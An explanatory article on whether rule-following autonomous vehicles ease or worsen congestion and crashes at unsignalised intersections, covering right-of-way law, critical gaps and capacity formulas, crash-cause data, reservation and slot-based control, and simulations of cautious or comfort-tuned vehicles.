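# Whether rule-following autonomous vehicles ease or worsen congestion and collisions at unsignalised intersections

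## Intersections without traffic lights and how drivers accept gaps

An autonomous vehicle (AV) has an automated system that does all the driving within its operating area. Unsignalised intersections have no working traffic lights, so only signs, markings and general right-of-way rules determine who goes first. Researchers disagree about how AVs will affect traffic there. In *Emergent Crossing Regimes of Identical Autonomous Vehicles at an Uncontrolled Intersection*, Safarov, Kent and colleagues (2021) describe two expectations before running their own simulation. One is that AVs will outperform people because they sense more of their surroundings and can communicate. The other is that they will behave simplistically, follow the rules rigidly and worsen congestion. Critics add that impatient drivers may run into AVs that wait too long. Other researchers argue that AVs must negotiate their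 way through as people do. According to a figure cited by Safarov and colleagues, more than a third of road accidents happen at intersections of all kinds.

### Who has the right of way

Unsignalised intersections are the most common kind in the United States, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Its national manual on signs and markings, the *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), ranks the forms of control from least to most restrictive: no control, yield signs, stop signs on the minor road only, and stop signs on every approach. Engineers should choose the least restrictive form that is safe and efficient enough for the place.

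At a priority intersection, minor-road traffic must stop or yield to major-road traffic. Under section 21802 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver at a stop sign must stop, then yield to any vehicle "approaching so closely as to constitute an immediate hazard", and keep yielding until he or she can proceed "with reasonable safety". Once the driver has done so and starts to enter, approaching drivers must yield to the entering car. Section 21803 applies the same test at yield signs, where a driver need not always stop. Neither section gives a gap in seconds. The British Highway Code's *Road junctions rules 170 to 183* use equally open wording, requiring a driver at a stop sign to wait behind the line for "a safe gap".

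At an all-way stop, drivers on every approach must stop, then go in order of arrival. If two arrive together, the driver on the left gives way to the one on the right. There is no major road, so drivers take turns instead of looking for a gap in a stream of traffic. All-way stops suit roads that carry similar amounts of traffic, and FHWA warns that they work less well where the volumes differ substantially.

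An uncontrolled intersection has no signs or signals on any approach. The Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) explains in *Selection of Appropriate Control* that drivers in the United States must yield to anyone already in the intersection, and that when two vehicles approach at about the same time, the one on the left yields. At a T-intersection, the through street has priority instead. FHWA's manual suggests leaving an intersection uncontrolled only where fewer than about 1,000 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians enter it in a day. In Britain, nobody has priority at an unmarked crossroads, according to *Unmarked crossroads* by the motoring organisation RAC, which advises everybody to slow down and be ready to stop. An AV programmed to follow priority rules would therefore have none to apply there.

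When traffic lights fail and two vehicles enter an intersection from different roads at the same time, Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code requires the driver on the left to yield to the driver on the right. A power cut can therefore leave drivers taking turns at an intersection far busier than any an engineer would leave without lights.

### Gaps, critical gaps and follow-up times

A driver waiting on a minor road looks for a gap between vehicles on the major road. Engineers measure this gap as the time in seconds between one vehicle passing and the next, and often call it a headway. Deciding to enter or cross during that time is called gap acceptance.

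The critical gap is the shortest gap that a typical waiting driver will accept. Analysts cannot observe it directly, so they estimate its average from the gaps that many drivers reject and accept. A driver who rejects gaps of three and five seconds and then accepts one of eight, for example, has a critical gap between five and eight seconds. The follow-up time is the interval between queued vehicles entering one after another during the same long gap, and a roadside observer can measure it directly. Troutbeck and Brilon's *Unsignalized Intersection Theory* gives the example of a 40-second gap in which 17 of 20 queued cars turn right, on average 2.33 seconds apart.

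The standard American values come from the sixth edition of the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the engineers' reference for how much traffic a road can carry. For a major road with one lane in each direction they are:

| Movement | Critical gap (s) | Follow-up time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn from the major road | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Right turn from the minor road | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Straight across from the minor road | 6.5 | 4.0 |
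| Left turn from the minor road | 7.1 | 3.5 |

Drivers want longer gaps for harder manoeuvres. The harder manoeuvres also have lower priority. For example, a driver turning left out of the minor road has to yield to almost everyone, including most of the traffic coming from the minor road opposite.

These are averages over many sites, and the field research behind them found considerable variation. *Critical Gap and Follow-Up Time*, a National Academies chapter from that research, reports a much longer critical gap for heavy vehicles than for cars, and a longer one on uphill approaches. The researchers also split long video recordings of two intersections into quarter-hours and found that the critical gap fell as the average delay rose, which bears directly on the dispute about AVs. Drivers who have waited longer, or who see others waiting, accept shorter gaps.

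### How many vehicles can get through

Capacity is the largest number of vehicles per hour that an approach or an intersection can pass. For one minor-road movement facing random arrivals on the major road, the manual uses this formula:

c = v·exp(−v·tc/3600) / (1 − exp(−v·tf/3600))

Here c is the capacity in vehicles per hour, v is the number of vehicles per hour with priority over the waiting driver, and tc and tf are the critical gap and follow-up time in seconds. The 3600 converts hours to seconds.

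If v vehicles pass in an hour, they leave v gaps. When vehicles arrive at random, the share of gaps lasting at least t seconds is exp(−v·t/3600), so the formula's numerator is the number of gaps per hour long enough for at least one car to enter. A second car can follow if the gap lasts at least tc + tf seconds, a third if it lasts at least tc + 2tf, and so on. The number of gaps long enough shrinks by the same factor with each extra car, and summing that series gives the division by the denominator.

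For a right turn, the manual's values are a critical gap of 6.2 seconds and a follow-up time of 3.3 seconds. If 600 vehicles an hour pass in the near lane of the road being joined, the average gap is six seconds, which is slightly too short. But gaps vary in random traffic, and about 36% last 6.2 seconds or more, which makes roughly 213 usable gaps an hour. Each admits about 2.4 cars on average, so the capacity is about 505 vehicles an hour.

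With 600 priority vehicles an hour and all else equal, raising every driver's critical gap by one second, to 7.2 seconds, cuts capacity from 505 to about 427 vehicles an hour, a loss of 15%. Lowering it to 5.2 seconds raises capacity to about 596. The loss from the extra second grows with priority traffic, from about 5% at 200 vehicles an hour to 28% at 1,200, where capacity is already much smaller. At 600 priority vehicles an hour, adding one second to the follow-up time between queued cars has a slightly larger effect than adding one to the critical gap, cutting capacity to about 417.

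The formula rests on assumptions that Troutbeck and Brilon call unrealistic. It treats all drivers as identical and each driver as consistent, never refusing one gap and then taking a shorter one. Differences between drivers lower the true capacity and inconsistency raises it, so the two errors nearly cancel, leaving a discrepancy of a few percent. AVs running the same software would fit these assumptions better than human drivers do, so the assumptions give no obvious reason to distrust the formula for AVs. The formula also assumes that vehicles arrive at random, which is less realistic in cities because upstream traffic lights release vehicles in platoons.

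*Modeling Traffic Flow at an Urban Unsignalized Intersection* (Ruskin and Wang, 2002) provides a rough check using a different kind of model, which divides the road into cells and lets simulated drivers enter when enough cells are empty. "Rational" drivers needed three free cells and "conservative" drivers at least four, each cell being about one second of travel. When all drivers changed from rational to conservative, the capacity of the minor road fell by 17%, 22% and 35% in the three traffic scenarios tested. In mixed populations, the loss was roughly proportional to the share of conservative drivers. Ruskin and Wang had no field data on how many drivers belong in each category, so these percentages show only how sensitive the model is to driver behaviour. They are of the same order as the losses that the formula gives for one extra second.

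All-way stops need a different calculation because drivers take turns. The National Academies' *Reliability and Quality of Service Evaluation Methods for Rural Highways* (2024) reproduces the method from the manual's seventh edition. On a single-lane approach with nobody else at the intersection, one car can leave every 3.9 seconds. With cars waiting on all three other approaches, the interval grows to 9.6 seconds. At that rate, the four approaches together handle 1,500 vehicles an hour. If every car hesitated one second longer and cars went strictly one at a time, a full round would take 13.6 seconds and the total would drop to about 1,060 vehicles an hour. The loss would be smaller when cars on opposite approaches go together, as they often do.

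### What an AV does at a stop line

An AV stopped on a minor road must decide when to drive straight across the major road. Designs differ, but this decision can be described in four steps.

An autonomous vehicle first has to detect every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian whose path might cross its own, and measure the distance and speed of each, using cameras, radar and laser sensors. Parked vans and hedges block these sensors much as they block a driver's view. If the sensors don't reach far enough up the road, the car may have to edge forward until they do, or assume that something is coming.

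The software then estimates when each road user will reach the point where the paths cross. A vehicle 100 metres away travelling at 13 to 15 metres per second will arrive in 6.7 to 7.7 seconds, and cautious software uses the lower figure. The software also has to estimate what each driver intends to do. The Highway Code warns human drivers not to assume that a vehicle signalling a turn will turn, and the same uncertainty applies to autonomous vehicles. Software that treats every signalling car as though it might carry straight on will miss some usable gaps.

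In the third step, the car compares the time available with the time it needs plus a buffer. A 4.4-metre car accelerating from rest at 1.5 metres per second squared takes about 4.1 seconds to clear an 8-metre-wide road. With the two-second buffer that Safarov and colleagues used in their simulation, it needs about 6.1 seconds, close to the 6.5 that the *Highway Capacity Manual* gives for human drivers making the same crossing. With a three-second buffer, it needs about 7.1 seconds. If the car kept the two-second buffer but accelerated at 2.5 metres per second squared, it would need just over five seconds, though passengers might find the acceleration uncomfortable.

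If the car waits, the software repeats the whole sequence, typically several times a second, until a gap is long enough. If the car goes, the software keeps checking, because an approaching driver may speed up or a cyclist may appear, and the car can still brake for part of the way.

The sum in the third step is the AV's critical gap. Researchers estimate human drivers' critical gaps from the roadside, but an AV's follows from choices about acceleration, buffer and the treatment of uncertainty, and engineers can change it with a software update. Unless engineers have programmed or trained it to do otherwise, an AV that has waited for two minutes requires the same gap as one that has just arrived, unlike the drivers in the American field research, whose critical gaps changed as they waited.

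### Three meanings of "rule-following"

"Rule-following" can refer to how engineers program a car's decisions, whether the car obeys traffic law, or how much spare time it requires before entering a gap. People who predict that rule-following cars will cause jams and people who predict that they will prevent crashes are therefore not always talking about the same cars.

With hand-written decision rules, engineers specify the conditions under which the car goes, waits or brakes, and the software works through them in order. Each simulated car in Safarov and colleagues' work, for example, first tries to cross ahead of the conflicting vehicle, then behind it, and stops at the junction if neither is possible. A learned system instead derives its behaviour from large amounts of recorded or simulated driving. Knowing which method a car uses is little help in predicting whether its decisions will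 be lawful or timid. Engineers could write a rule that lets the car roll slowly past an empty stop line, which would be illegal. A learned system can be thoroughly law-abiding if its makers train it on lawful driving or check its plans against the traffic code before the car acts on them.

Traffic law is fairly exact about making a full stop, waiting for one's turn and yielding to the car on the right, but not about how large a gap a driver must wait for. Under terms such as "immediate hazard" and "reasonable safety", a driver may take a six-second gap or wait for a nine-second one, and both choices are equally lawful. Strict obedience probably affects traffic more through the follow-up time, which is the interval between departures from a queue. People often roll forward behind the car in front, so this interval gets longer if every car comes to a complete stop at the line.

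Large safety buffers are a design setting that the law does not require. They directly raise the critical gap, and in the worked example one extra second of buffer reduces capacity by 15%. A company might choose a large buffer because its sensor readings are uncertain at long range, because its passengers dislike close calls, or because a crash would cost it more than a delay. A system that learned by copying nervous drivers would also have large buffers, even if nobody had written a rule for them.

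A car can have any of these properties without the others. The simulated cars just mentioned follow hand-written rules with a two-second buffer, at a crossing with no priority rule to obey. If AVs turn out to hold up traffic at priority intersections because their buffers are too large, the remedy is to shorten the buffers, which doesn't require making the cars break the law or replacing their software with a learned system. If full stops and strict turn-taking cause the delay, shortening the buffers will do little, and the choice is between accepting the delay and changing either the law or how strictly the cars obey it.

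### Why capacity, delay and collisions need separate measures

Capacity is a ceiling. Delay, the extra travel time that a vehicle loses at the intersection, depends on how close the traffic comes to that ceiling. A common approximation, which Troutbeck and Brilon derive from queuing theory, makes the average delay in seconds equal to 3,600 divided by the difference between capacity and demand. It assumes that conditions hold steady long enough for the queue to settle. Applied to the right turn in the example, with 600 priority vehicles an hour, it gives these results:

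| Critical gap (s) | Capacity (vehicles/h) | Average delay with 200 vehicles/h waiting to turn (s) | Average delay with 400 vehicles/h (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 596 | 9 | 18 |
| 6.2 | 505 | 12 | 34 |
| 7.2 | 427 | 16 | 132 |

With 200 cars an hour on the minor road, an extra second of caution adds about four seconds to each driver's delay, which few would notice. With 400 cars an hour, it nearly quadruples the delay. The 132-second figure is too high for a short rush hour, because traffic would ease before the queue reached its full theoretical length, but the extra caution would still increase delay. A trial of cautious AVs on quiet streets could therefore show almost no added delay and still be a poor guide to busy streets.

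The *Highway Capacity Manual* does not grade the overall delay at a priority intersection, because the many major-road drivers who pass without stopping would lower the average and hide a long queue on the minor road. It grades each minor-road movement separately, and any movement with a delay over 50 seconds gets an F.

Capacity and delay do not measure collisions. The critical gap describes what drivers accept, which may be unsafe. Collisions are also too rare to measure by watching an intersection briefly. FHWA's manual lists crashes and traffic volume as separate grounds for installing an all-way stop, and at a four-way intersection, five reported crashes of a relevant type within twelve months are enough. If 6,000 vehicles a day used that intersection, five crashes would mean about one for every 440,000 vehicles. An afternoon of video would measure delay there quite well but would almost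 certainly record no crash. Researchers therefore use crash records covering millions of miles, or they count near-collisions in a traffic simulation, called simulated conflicts, as a stand-in for crash risk.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. A longer critical gap gives the AV more room in front of crossing traffic and should reduce crashes in which one car hits the side of another. The same hesitation may increase front-to-rear crashes if the driver behind expects the AV to go and it does not. Delay can also endanger other people. For pedestrians waiting to cross a major road without a signal, the *Highway Capacity Manual* considers risk-taking likely once the average wait passes 30 seconds, and drivers in the field research accepted shorter gaps when delays were long. Someone stuck behind a waiting AV may take a poor gap a minute later and hit a third car, a crash that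 would be missing from records limited to collisions involving AVs.

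## The case that autonomous vehicles will do better than human drivers

Proponents argue that most drivers who cause collisions at intersections did not look properly or misjudged what other traffic would do, and that an AV with sensors on all sides and constant attention should not make those mistakes. Because it measures other vehicles' position and speed better than a person can, it could also enter shorter gaps safely, which would let more vehicles through. If AVs also exchanged messages, two crossing streams could pass between each other without stopping. Critics dispute each of these claims, but AVs could reduce collisions even if they don't ease congestion.

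### How people crash at intersections

In the United States, about a quarter of traffic deaths and half of traffic injuries happen at intersections, according to FHWA's *About Intersection Safety*. In 2022, 12,036 of the country's 42,514 traffic deaths involved an intersection. Of those, 4,204 were at intersections with traffic lights, and the other 7,832 (65%) were at unsignalised ones. FHWA's figures include driveways, few of which have lights, so the unsignalised share is probably lower for intersections alone.

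*Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has newer figures that count vehicles instead of deaths. Half of the 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2023 crashed at or near an intersection, as did 30% of the vehicles in fatal crashes. Of that 30%, about 49% were at a stop sign or had no traffic control, and 41% were at a traffic light. These figures don't account for how many vehicles use each kind of intersection, so they don't show that a driver is in more danger at a stop sign than at a light.

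The most detailed evidence on causes is much older. *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* (Choi, 2010) analysed a national survey in which investigators went to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) explains that the survey covered 5,471 crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that were serious enough for an ambulance call and a tow truck. Investigators normally recorded one "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable.

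Choi classed 36% of the crashes as intersection-related because a vehicle was turning or crossing at an intersection. In 96% of those, the critical reason was something the driver did or failed to do. The commonest was "inadequate surveillance", roughly a failure to look properly, at 44% of the driver-related cases. Choi also gives counts by the type of control on the driver's road. Leaving out errors that investigators could not classify, they work out as follows:

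| Critical reason | Traffic light | Stop sign | No control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate surveillance | 47% | 59% | 53% |
| Distraction or inattention | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| False assumption about another road user | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| Illegal manoeuvre | 9% | 8% | 2% |
| Turned with an obstructed view | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Misjudged a gap or another vehicle's speed | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% | 3% |

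At stop signs, poor surveillance, distraction and inattention account for almost 70% of the cases, which strongly supports the optimists' starting point. Nearly nine in ten of the cases in the "no control" column involved a left turn. Many of these drivers were probably turning off a main road at an intersection where only the side road has a stop sign.

Among crashes involving drivers aged 65 and over, 54% were intersection-related, compared with 33% for drivers aged 20 and under. Drivers aged 55 and over also misjudged gaps at stop signs more often than Choi's statistical model predicted. Radar measures an approaching car's speed directly, so automation should correct this weakness.

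Choi warns that the critical reason is subjective, may not be the cause of the crash and does not assign fault. The definition of an intersection-related crash also covers only turning and crossing, so it leaves out crashes in which a driver runs into the back of a car waiting at the line. Critics expect hesitant AVs to cause that kind of crash, and these figures don't measure how common it is.

### Driver error and the crashes that automation would remove

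Blaming a driver for a crash does not show that an AV would have avoided it. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tested the inference on the same survey. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted the driver-related factors in each crash into five groups:

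- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction, blocked visibility or noticing a hazard too late
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or what another road user would do
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution, such as swerving the wrong way or overcorrecting
- incapacitation, such as drunkenness, illness or falling asleep.

They then imagined that every vehicle was self-driving, never failed to perceive a hazard and could not be incapacitated. Crashes that involved only perception errors made up 23% of the total, and crashes with an incapacitated driver another 10%. The remaining 67% could still happen if AVs made decisions as people do. Planning and deciding played a part in 41% of all crashes, execution in 23% and predicting in 17%. The last three figures add up to more than 67% because one crash can have several factors.

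The 33% figure covers all crashes. The share is probably higher at intersections, where inadequate surveillance was the critical reason in 44% of Choi's driver-related cases, compared with 7% of those elsewhere. It is hard to say how much higher, because Mueller and colleagues counted a crash as preventable by better perception only if no other kind of error contributed, whereas Choi used a single reason for each crash. A crash in which the driver failed to look and was also speeding might count towards both Choi's surveillance figure and the 67% that could remain.

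The 67% describes AVs that copy human decisions, so it should not be read as a forecast. Many of the planning errors were speeding and illegal manoeuvres, which a car that strictly follows the traffic code would not commit. The analysis therefore gives a reason to want rule-following AVs. The IIHS argues that designers must put safety ahead of passengers' preferences where the two conflict.

Obeying the law does much less to prevent errors in prediction and execution. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) cites the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The automated system had trouble identifying Herzberg at the side of the road, then failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, and then failed to take the right evasive action. That vehicle is long out of date, and crash records from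 AVs now on public roads are a better test of the safety claim than any reclassification of human crashes. But the sequence shows why avoiding a collision takes more than early detection.

### All-round sensing and constant attention

A human driver at a stop line has to look left and right in turn while the traffic keeps changing, whereas an AV watches every direction at once and is not distracted by a phone. An AV should also respond faster. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025) models traffic with average reaction times of 0.1 seconds for AVs and 1.5 seconds for human drivers. A car travelling at 47 km/h covers about 18 metres in the extra 1.4 seconds. These reaction times are modelling assumptions, and real software may take longer when it cannot reliably classify what it has detected, as happened in Tempe.

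Attention doesn't help a car detect what is behind a building or a parked van. In Choi's data, turning with an obstructed view accounted for 8% of the classified cases at stop signs and 17% where the driver's road had no traffic control. The obstruction was usually another vehicle in traffic.

AVs may have a modest advantage when the view is blocked, because engineers can mount sensors on the roof or at the front corners. These give a view past some obstacles sooner than a driver gets from a couple of metres behind the front bumper. The larger advantage is that an AV can edge forward until it has a clear view, or not go at all, whereas the people in these crashes turned without one. IIHS wants this kind of caution, including driving more slowly than a person would when visibility is poor. It should prevent crashes but may add delay at blocked corners.

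Messages between vehicles could reduce that disadvantage, because a hidden car could broadcast its position and speed if it had the equipment to do so. Hidden pedestrians and cyclists would usually remain undetected.

### Whether better observers will take shorter gaps

The congestion argument depends on the critical gap, which the *Highway Capacity Manual* puts at 6.5 seconds for human drivers going straight across a major road. The crossing took about 4.1 seconds in the earlier example, so a person has about 2.4 seconds to spare. Some of that time covers slow reactions and errors in judging speed. Optimists argue that an AV needs less spare time because it reacts faster and measures speed more accurately.

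The capacity formula shows what is at stake. With 600 priority vehicles an hour and the manual's follow-up time of 4 seconds, a single-lane approach has these capacities:

| Driver | Spare time (s) | Gap required (s) | Capacity (vehicles/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, manual's average | 2.4 | 6.5 | 417 |
| AV, one-second buffer | 1 | 5.1 | 527 |
| AV, two-second buffer | 2 | 6.1 | 446 |
| AV, three-second buffer | 3 | 7.1 | 378 |

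An AV with a one-second buffer would raise capacity by about a quarter, and one with a three-second buffer would lower it by nearly a tenth. Faster reactions could also shorten the follow-up time, since each car in a queue could move off almost as soon as the one ahead did. Cutting the follow-up time from 4 seconds to 3 would raise capacity from the human figure of 417 to about 516. At a stop sign, though, each car must still stop at the line, which limits the saving.

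Designers do not have to choose the one-second buffer just because a car has good sensors. Safarov and colleagues gave their simulated cars two seconds, both to guarantee that they would not collide and to keep passengers comfortable, and comfort depends little on how well a car detects its surroundings.

The safety and capacity arguments for AVs are in tension. Designers can use better perception to keep more distance from other traffic, which improves safety, or to accept shorter gaps, which improves capacity. They can also divide the benefit, as the two-second buffer does in this example, but time added to the safety margin can't also be used to shorten gaps. The IIHS recommendations favour safety. A single design therefore can't achieve both the full safety potential of cautious AVs and the full capacity potential of quick ones.

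### Reservations, slots and coordinated speeds

Two streams of traffic can cross without stopping if the cars on each road leave enough space for the cars on the other, and Safarov and colleagues calculate how much space they need. Each of their cars is 4.4 metres long and crosses a road 4 metres wide, so it travels 8.4 metres between entering the shared area and leaving it. With a two-second buffer ahead of every car, vehicles on the same road must be about 67 metres apart. At a little under 13 metres per second, one car per road crosses every 5.3 seconds, so the two roads together carry about 1,350 vehicles an hour. A one-second buffer would allow more than 2,000 vehicles an hour.

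Real traffic does not arrive in evenly spaced lines that happen to fit together. Something has to arrange it, and the best-known proposal is reservation-based control. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, set out the idea in *Multiagent Traffic Management* and developed it over several years. A computer at the intersection, called the intersection manager, takes the place of lights and signs. Dresner (2008), in *Extended Thesis Abstract for Doctoral Mentoring Program*, compares the process to calling ahead. It works like this:

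1. An approaching car sends the manager a request to cross, with details such as its expected arrival time, speed and route.
2. If the car already holds a reservation, the manager cancels it.
3. The manager treats the intersection as a grid of small tiles and works out which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
4. If another car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. The car slows down and asks again.
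5. If there is no conflict, the manager confirms the reservation, and the car must cross as it said it would.

If one car has reserved a tile from 10.0 to 10.6 seconds from now and a car on the other road requests it from 10.4 seconds, the manager rejects the second request. The second car can then slow slightly, arrive a fraction of a second later and cross without stopping. After a rejection, the manager also limits the distance from which a car can make a request, as *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes. Otherwise a car further back could reserve space that the car in front of it needs first.

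The basic version handles requests in the order they arrive. This resembles an all-way stop, except that the order depends on when cars send their requests, and they don't have to stop first. Later researchers replaced the queue with an auction, in which people in more of a hurry can pay for priority. In both versions, the manager's decisions replace the ordinary right-of-way rules, so a car follows the rules by keeping its reservation.

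In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) simulated a multiagent system for managing autonomous vehicles at intersections and found that it could significantly outperform both traffic lights and stop signs. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes the reduction in delay compared with traffic lights as drastic, but only if traffic is balanced between the roads and every vehicle is autonomous.

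*An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* acknowledges that the system also relies on special equipment at every intersection and on vehicles not breaking down catastrophically. A car that stalls in the middle of the grid blocks tiles that other cars have reserved, while cars are already approaching at speed. Dresner and Stone addressed this danger in a separate paper, *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (2008).

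The equipment is expensive, and many unsignalised intersections carry too little traffic to justify even traffic lights. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) therefore proposed a version in which cars negotiate directly by radio. This version keeps many of the benefits in light to moderate traffic and is the closest match to the intersections at issue here, but busy ones, where delay is worst, would still need a manager.

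Tachet and colleagues, in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (2016), borrowed slots from air traffic control. Each car gets a time to cross and adjusts its speed to arrive then. Using queuing theory, they calculated that slots could double an intersection's capacity compared with traffic lights. The result is theoretical and assumes that every car keeps to its slot.

Safarov and colleagues cite Zohdy and Rakha (2016) for the expectation that AVs will outperform human drivers. That paper proposed controlling cars' speeds through connected cruise control. A controller at the intersection receives each car's request and calculates a speed that will keep it clear of the others. The car slows slightly some distance away instead of stopping at the line and accelerating from rest. This again depends on cars that can communicate with the controller and will follow its instructions.

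### Robot vehicles among human drivers

Systems that need every car to take part are of little use while most cars have human drivers. In *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore studied traffic in which only some of the cars were AVs, which they call robot vehicles. They used traffic data from Colorado Springs to recreate complex intersections in a simulator, removed the traffic lights and let the AVs organise the other cars.

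Once within 30 metres of the intersection, each robot vehicle decides only whether to go or to stop at the entrance. It uses its own sensors to detect which parts of the intersection are occupied, and it receives queue lengths and waiting times from other robot vehicles. The software learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions in simulation and received a score for each, based on traffic flow and potential conflicts. All the robot vehicles learned the same policy, but each applies it independently, with no central controller.

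A minority of autonomous vehicles can have a large effect because each one that stops also stops everyone behind it, much as a red light would. An autonomous vehicle may therefore wait when it could legally go, to let a longer queue on another road clear.

Wang and colleagues found that congestion formed at 200 vehicles an hour without robot vehicles, but did not form at the real demand of 700 vehicles an hour when 5% of vehicles were robots. Once robot vehicles made up more than 60% of traffic, the average wait for all vehicles was generally shorter than with traffic lights. At one intersection, it was 26% shorter with 70% robot vehicles and 41% shorter with 90%.

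The 5% result is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated drivers are evidently much worse at taking turns than real people. They jam at 200 vehicles an hour, while real drivers at an all-way stop with one lane on each approach can pass about 1,500, by the *Highway Capacity Manual*'s method. The experiment shows that a few robot vehicles can bring order to an intersection that otherwise has none, but not that they would improve a stop-controlled intersection that already works. The comparison at 60% doesn't show this either, because it is with traffic lights.

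In further tests by Wang and colleagues, the system kept traffic moving when the lights suddenly failed, when the share of robot vehicles dropped from 90% to 50%, and when a fifth of messages went missing. It also worked at five intersections not used in training, where it beat traffic lights once robot vehicles made up 60–70% of traffic. All these results depend on simulated drivers who wait patiently behind a robot vehicle that has stopped for no reason they can see, whereas real drivers might sound the horn or pull round it.

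Some later research on mixed traffic keeps traffic lights. Sekar and Nezamoddini, for example, used reinforcement learning to adjust signal timing and vehicle movements together, and cut average delay by 24% compared with traditional methods. This approach may be more practical for a large junction, but it has little bearing on unsignalised intersections.

### Which gains need communication

A car that relies on its own sensors brings some benefit from its first day on the road, whatever other people are driving, while communication helps only when the other party has it too. If AVs make up 10% of traffic and are mixed in at random, at least one vehicle is autonomous in 19% of encounters between two vehicles, but both are in only 1%. When AVs make up half of traffic, the figures are 75% and 25%. Even at 90%, almost one encounter in five includes a human driver who cannot receive a message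 or hold a reservation.

| Gain | What it requires | Share of AVs required |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer crashes from not looking | The car's own sensors | Starts with the first AV |
| More cars entering from the minor road | The car's own sensors and a short buffer | Grows roughly with the AV share of the queue |
| Detecting vehicles hidden from view | Messages from the hidden vehicle | Low at first, because both vehicles need equipment |
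| Crossing streams that do not stop | Messages between cars, or with a manager | All or nearly all vehicles |
| Robot vehicles regulating other traffic | Sensors, and messages among the robot vehicles | 5% to prevent jams and about 60% to beat traffic lights, in simulation |

The gain from sensors has limits as well. If a human driver fails to look, the AV can brake or swerve but may still be hit. Being able to use shorter gaps also doesn't help an AV stuck behind a hesitant human driver on a single-lane approach.

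The simulations show the largest improvements in congestion when nearly all vehicles are connected, but Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that universal connection and central control will arrive soon. For some years, then, any improvement will depend mainly on how short a gap designers let AVs accept. A power cut would also disable an intersection manager along with the traffic lights, unless it had a backup supply, whereas vehicles that coordinate directly with each other could keep operating.

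## The case that strict rule-following will make congestion and collisions worse

Pessimists doubt that AV companies will let their cars take short gaps. They predict that cautious AVs will hold up the traffic behind them, get stuck when nobody leaves them a clear opening, lose their turn to drivers who know they will yield, and stop where the driver behind expects them to go. These problems have different causes, so a design change that fixes one may not fix the others. Much of the evidence dates from 2010 to 2017, when the AVs on public roads were mostly test vehicles with a person ready to take over.

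### Gentle driving and large safety margins

In *Autonomous cars: The tension between occupant experience and intersection capacity* (2015), Scott Le Vine, Alireza Zolfaghari and John Polak asked what would happen to traffic if AVs drove gently enough for their passengers to work or watch films. Car passengers seem to feel discomfort at lower accelerations than drivers do. Le Vine told the mapping company HERE (2015) that the team used comfort limits from trains because real-world data on AVs were scarce, while train limits are well defined and researchers know a lot about how train passengers spend their time.

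Greater Auckland's *Driverless cars to increase congestion* (2015), quoting the news site CityLab, describes a simulation of a four-way city intersection where a quarter of the cars were autonomous. Congestion was worse in all 16 scenarios than when humans drove every car. In some scenarios the AVs accelerated and braked like light-rail trains, and in others like high-speed trains, which are smoother still. Some also had longer yellow lights or longer following distances. The researchers simulated an hour of traffic 100 times for each scenario and compared the averages with those for all-human traffic.

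With the high-speed-rail limits, the intersection lost between 21% and 54% of its capacity, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Research on the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles on Traffic Flow* (2016), an evidence review by the consultancy Atkins. AVs made up only a quarter of the traffic. If they account for all the lost time, a 21% loss means that each AV uses as much of the intersection's time as two ordinary cars, and a 54% loss means that each uses as much as nearly six.

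The simulated intersection had traffic lights, so these percentages do not apply directly to unsignalised ones. At a light, a slow start wastes green time, and cars further back may miss the green. At a stop sign, a slow start lengthens the gap a car needs. The AV with a two-second buffer in the earlier example needed a gap of about 6.1 seconds when accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second squared it would need 7 seconds, and at 0.5 it would need 9. With 600 priority vehicles an hour, these longer gaps would cut the capacity of a minor road full of such cars from 446 vehicles an hour to 384 and 275 respectively. Slow starts would probably also lengthen the follow-up time, reducing capacity further.

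In Le Vine's study, simulated AVs reduced capacity because they accelerated and braked gently for passengers' comfort, which no traffic law requires. Safarov and colleagues cite the study for the view that AVs will worsen congestion by sticking rigidly to the rules, but it is better evidence about comfort settings than about obedience to the law.

Atkins reviewed more than 100 papers for the Department for Transport and found little research on priority intersections or British roundabouts. It found some evidence that the AVs of the time caused more delay at junctions than human drivers when the two shared the road. The review also explains why this might happen. Drivers pulling away from a stop line often follow the car in front more closely than is safe, and some of today's capacity depends on this. AVs that leave enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes at full force lose this capacity,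 although their faster reactions recover some of it.

Atkins then modelled the effects on British roads and found marked benefits only once AVs made up more than half of all cars, because until then they would probably drive defensively around human drivers, according to the RAC Foundation's *Traffic flow could initially be worse with autonomous vehicles* (2017). The expected losses were greatest on fast, busy roads. In towns, the modelling found benefits at peak times even with few AVs, including a 12% reduction in delays, according to the Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Driverless vehicles*. So the modelling only partly supports pessimism about city intersections.

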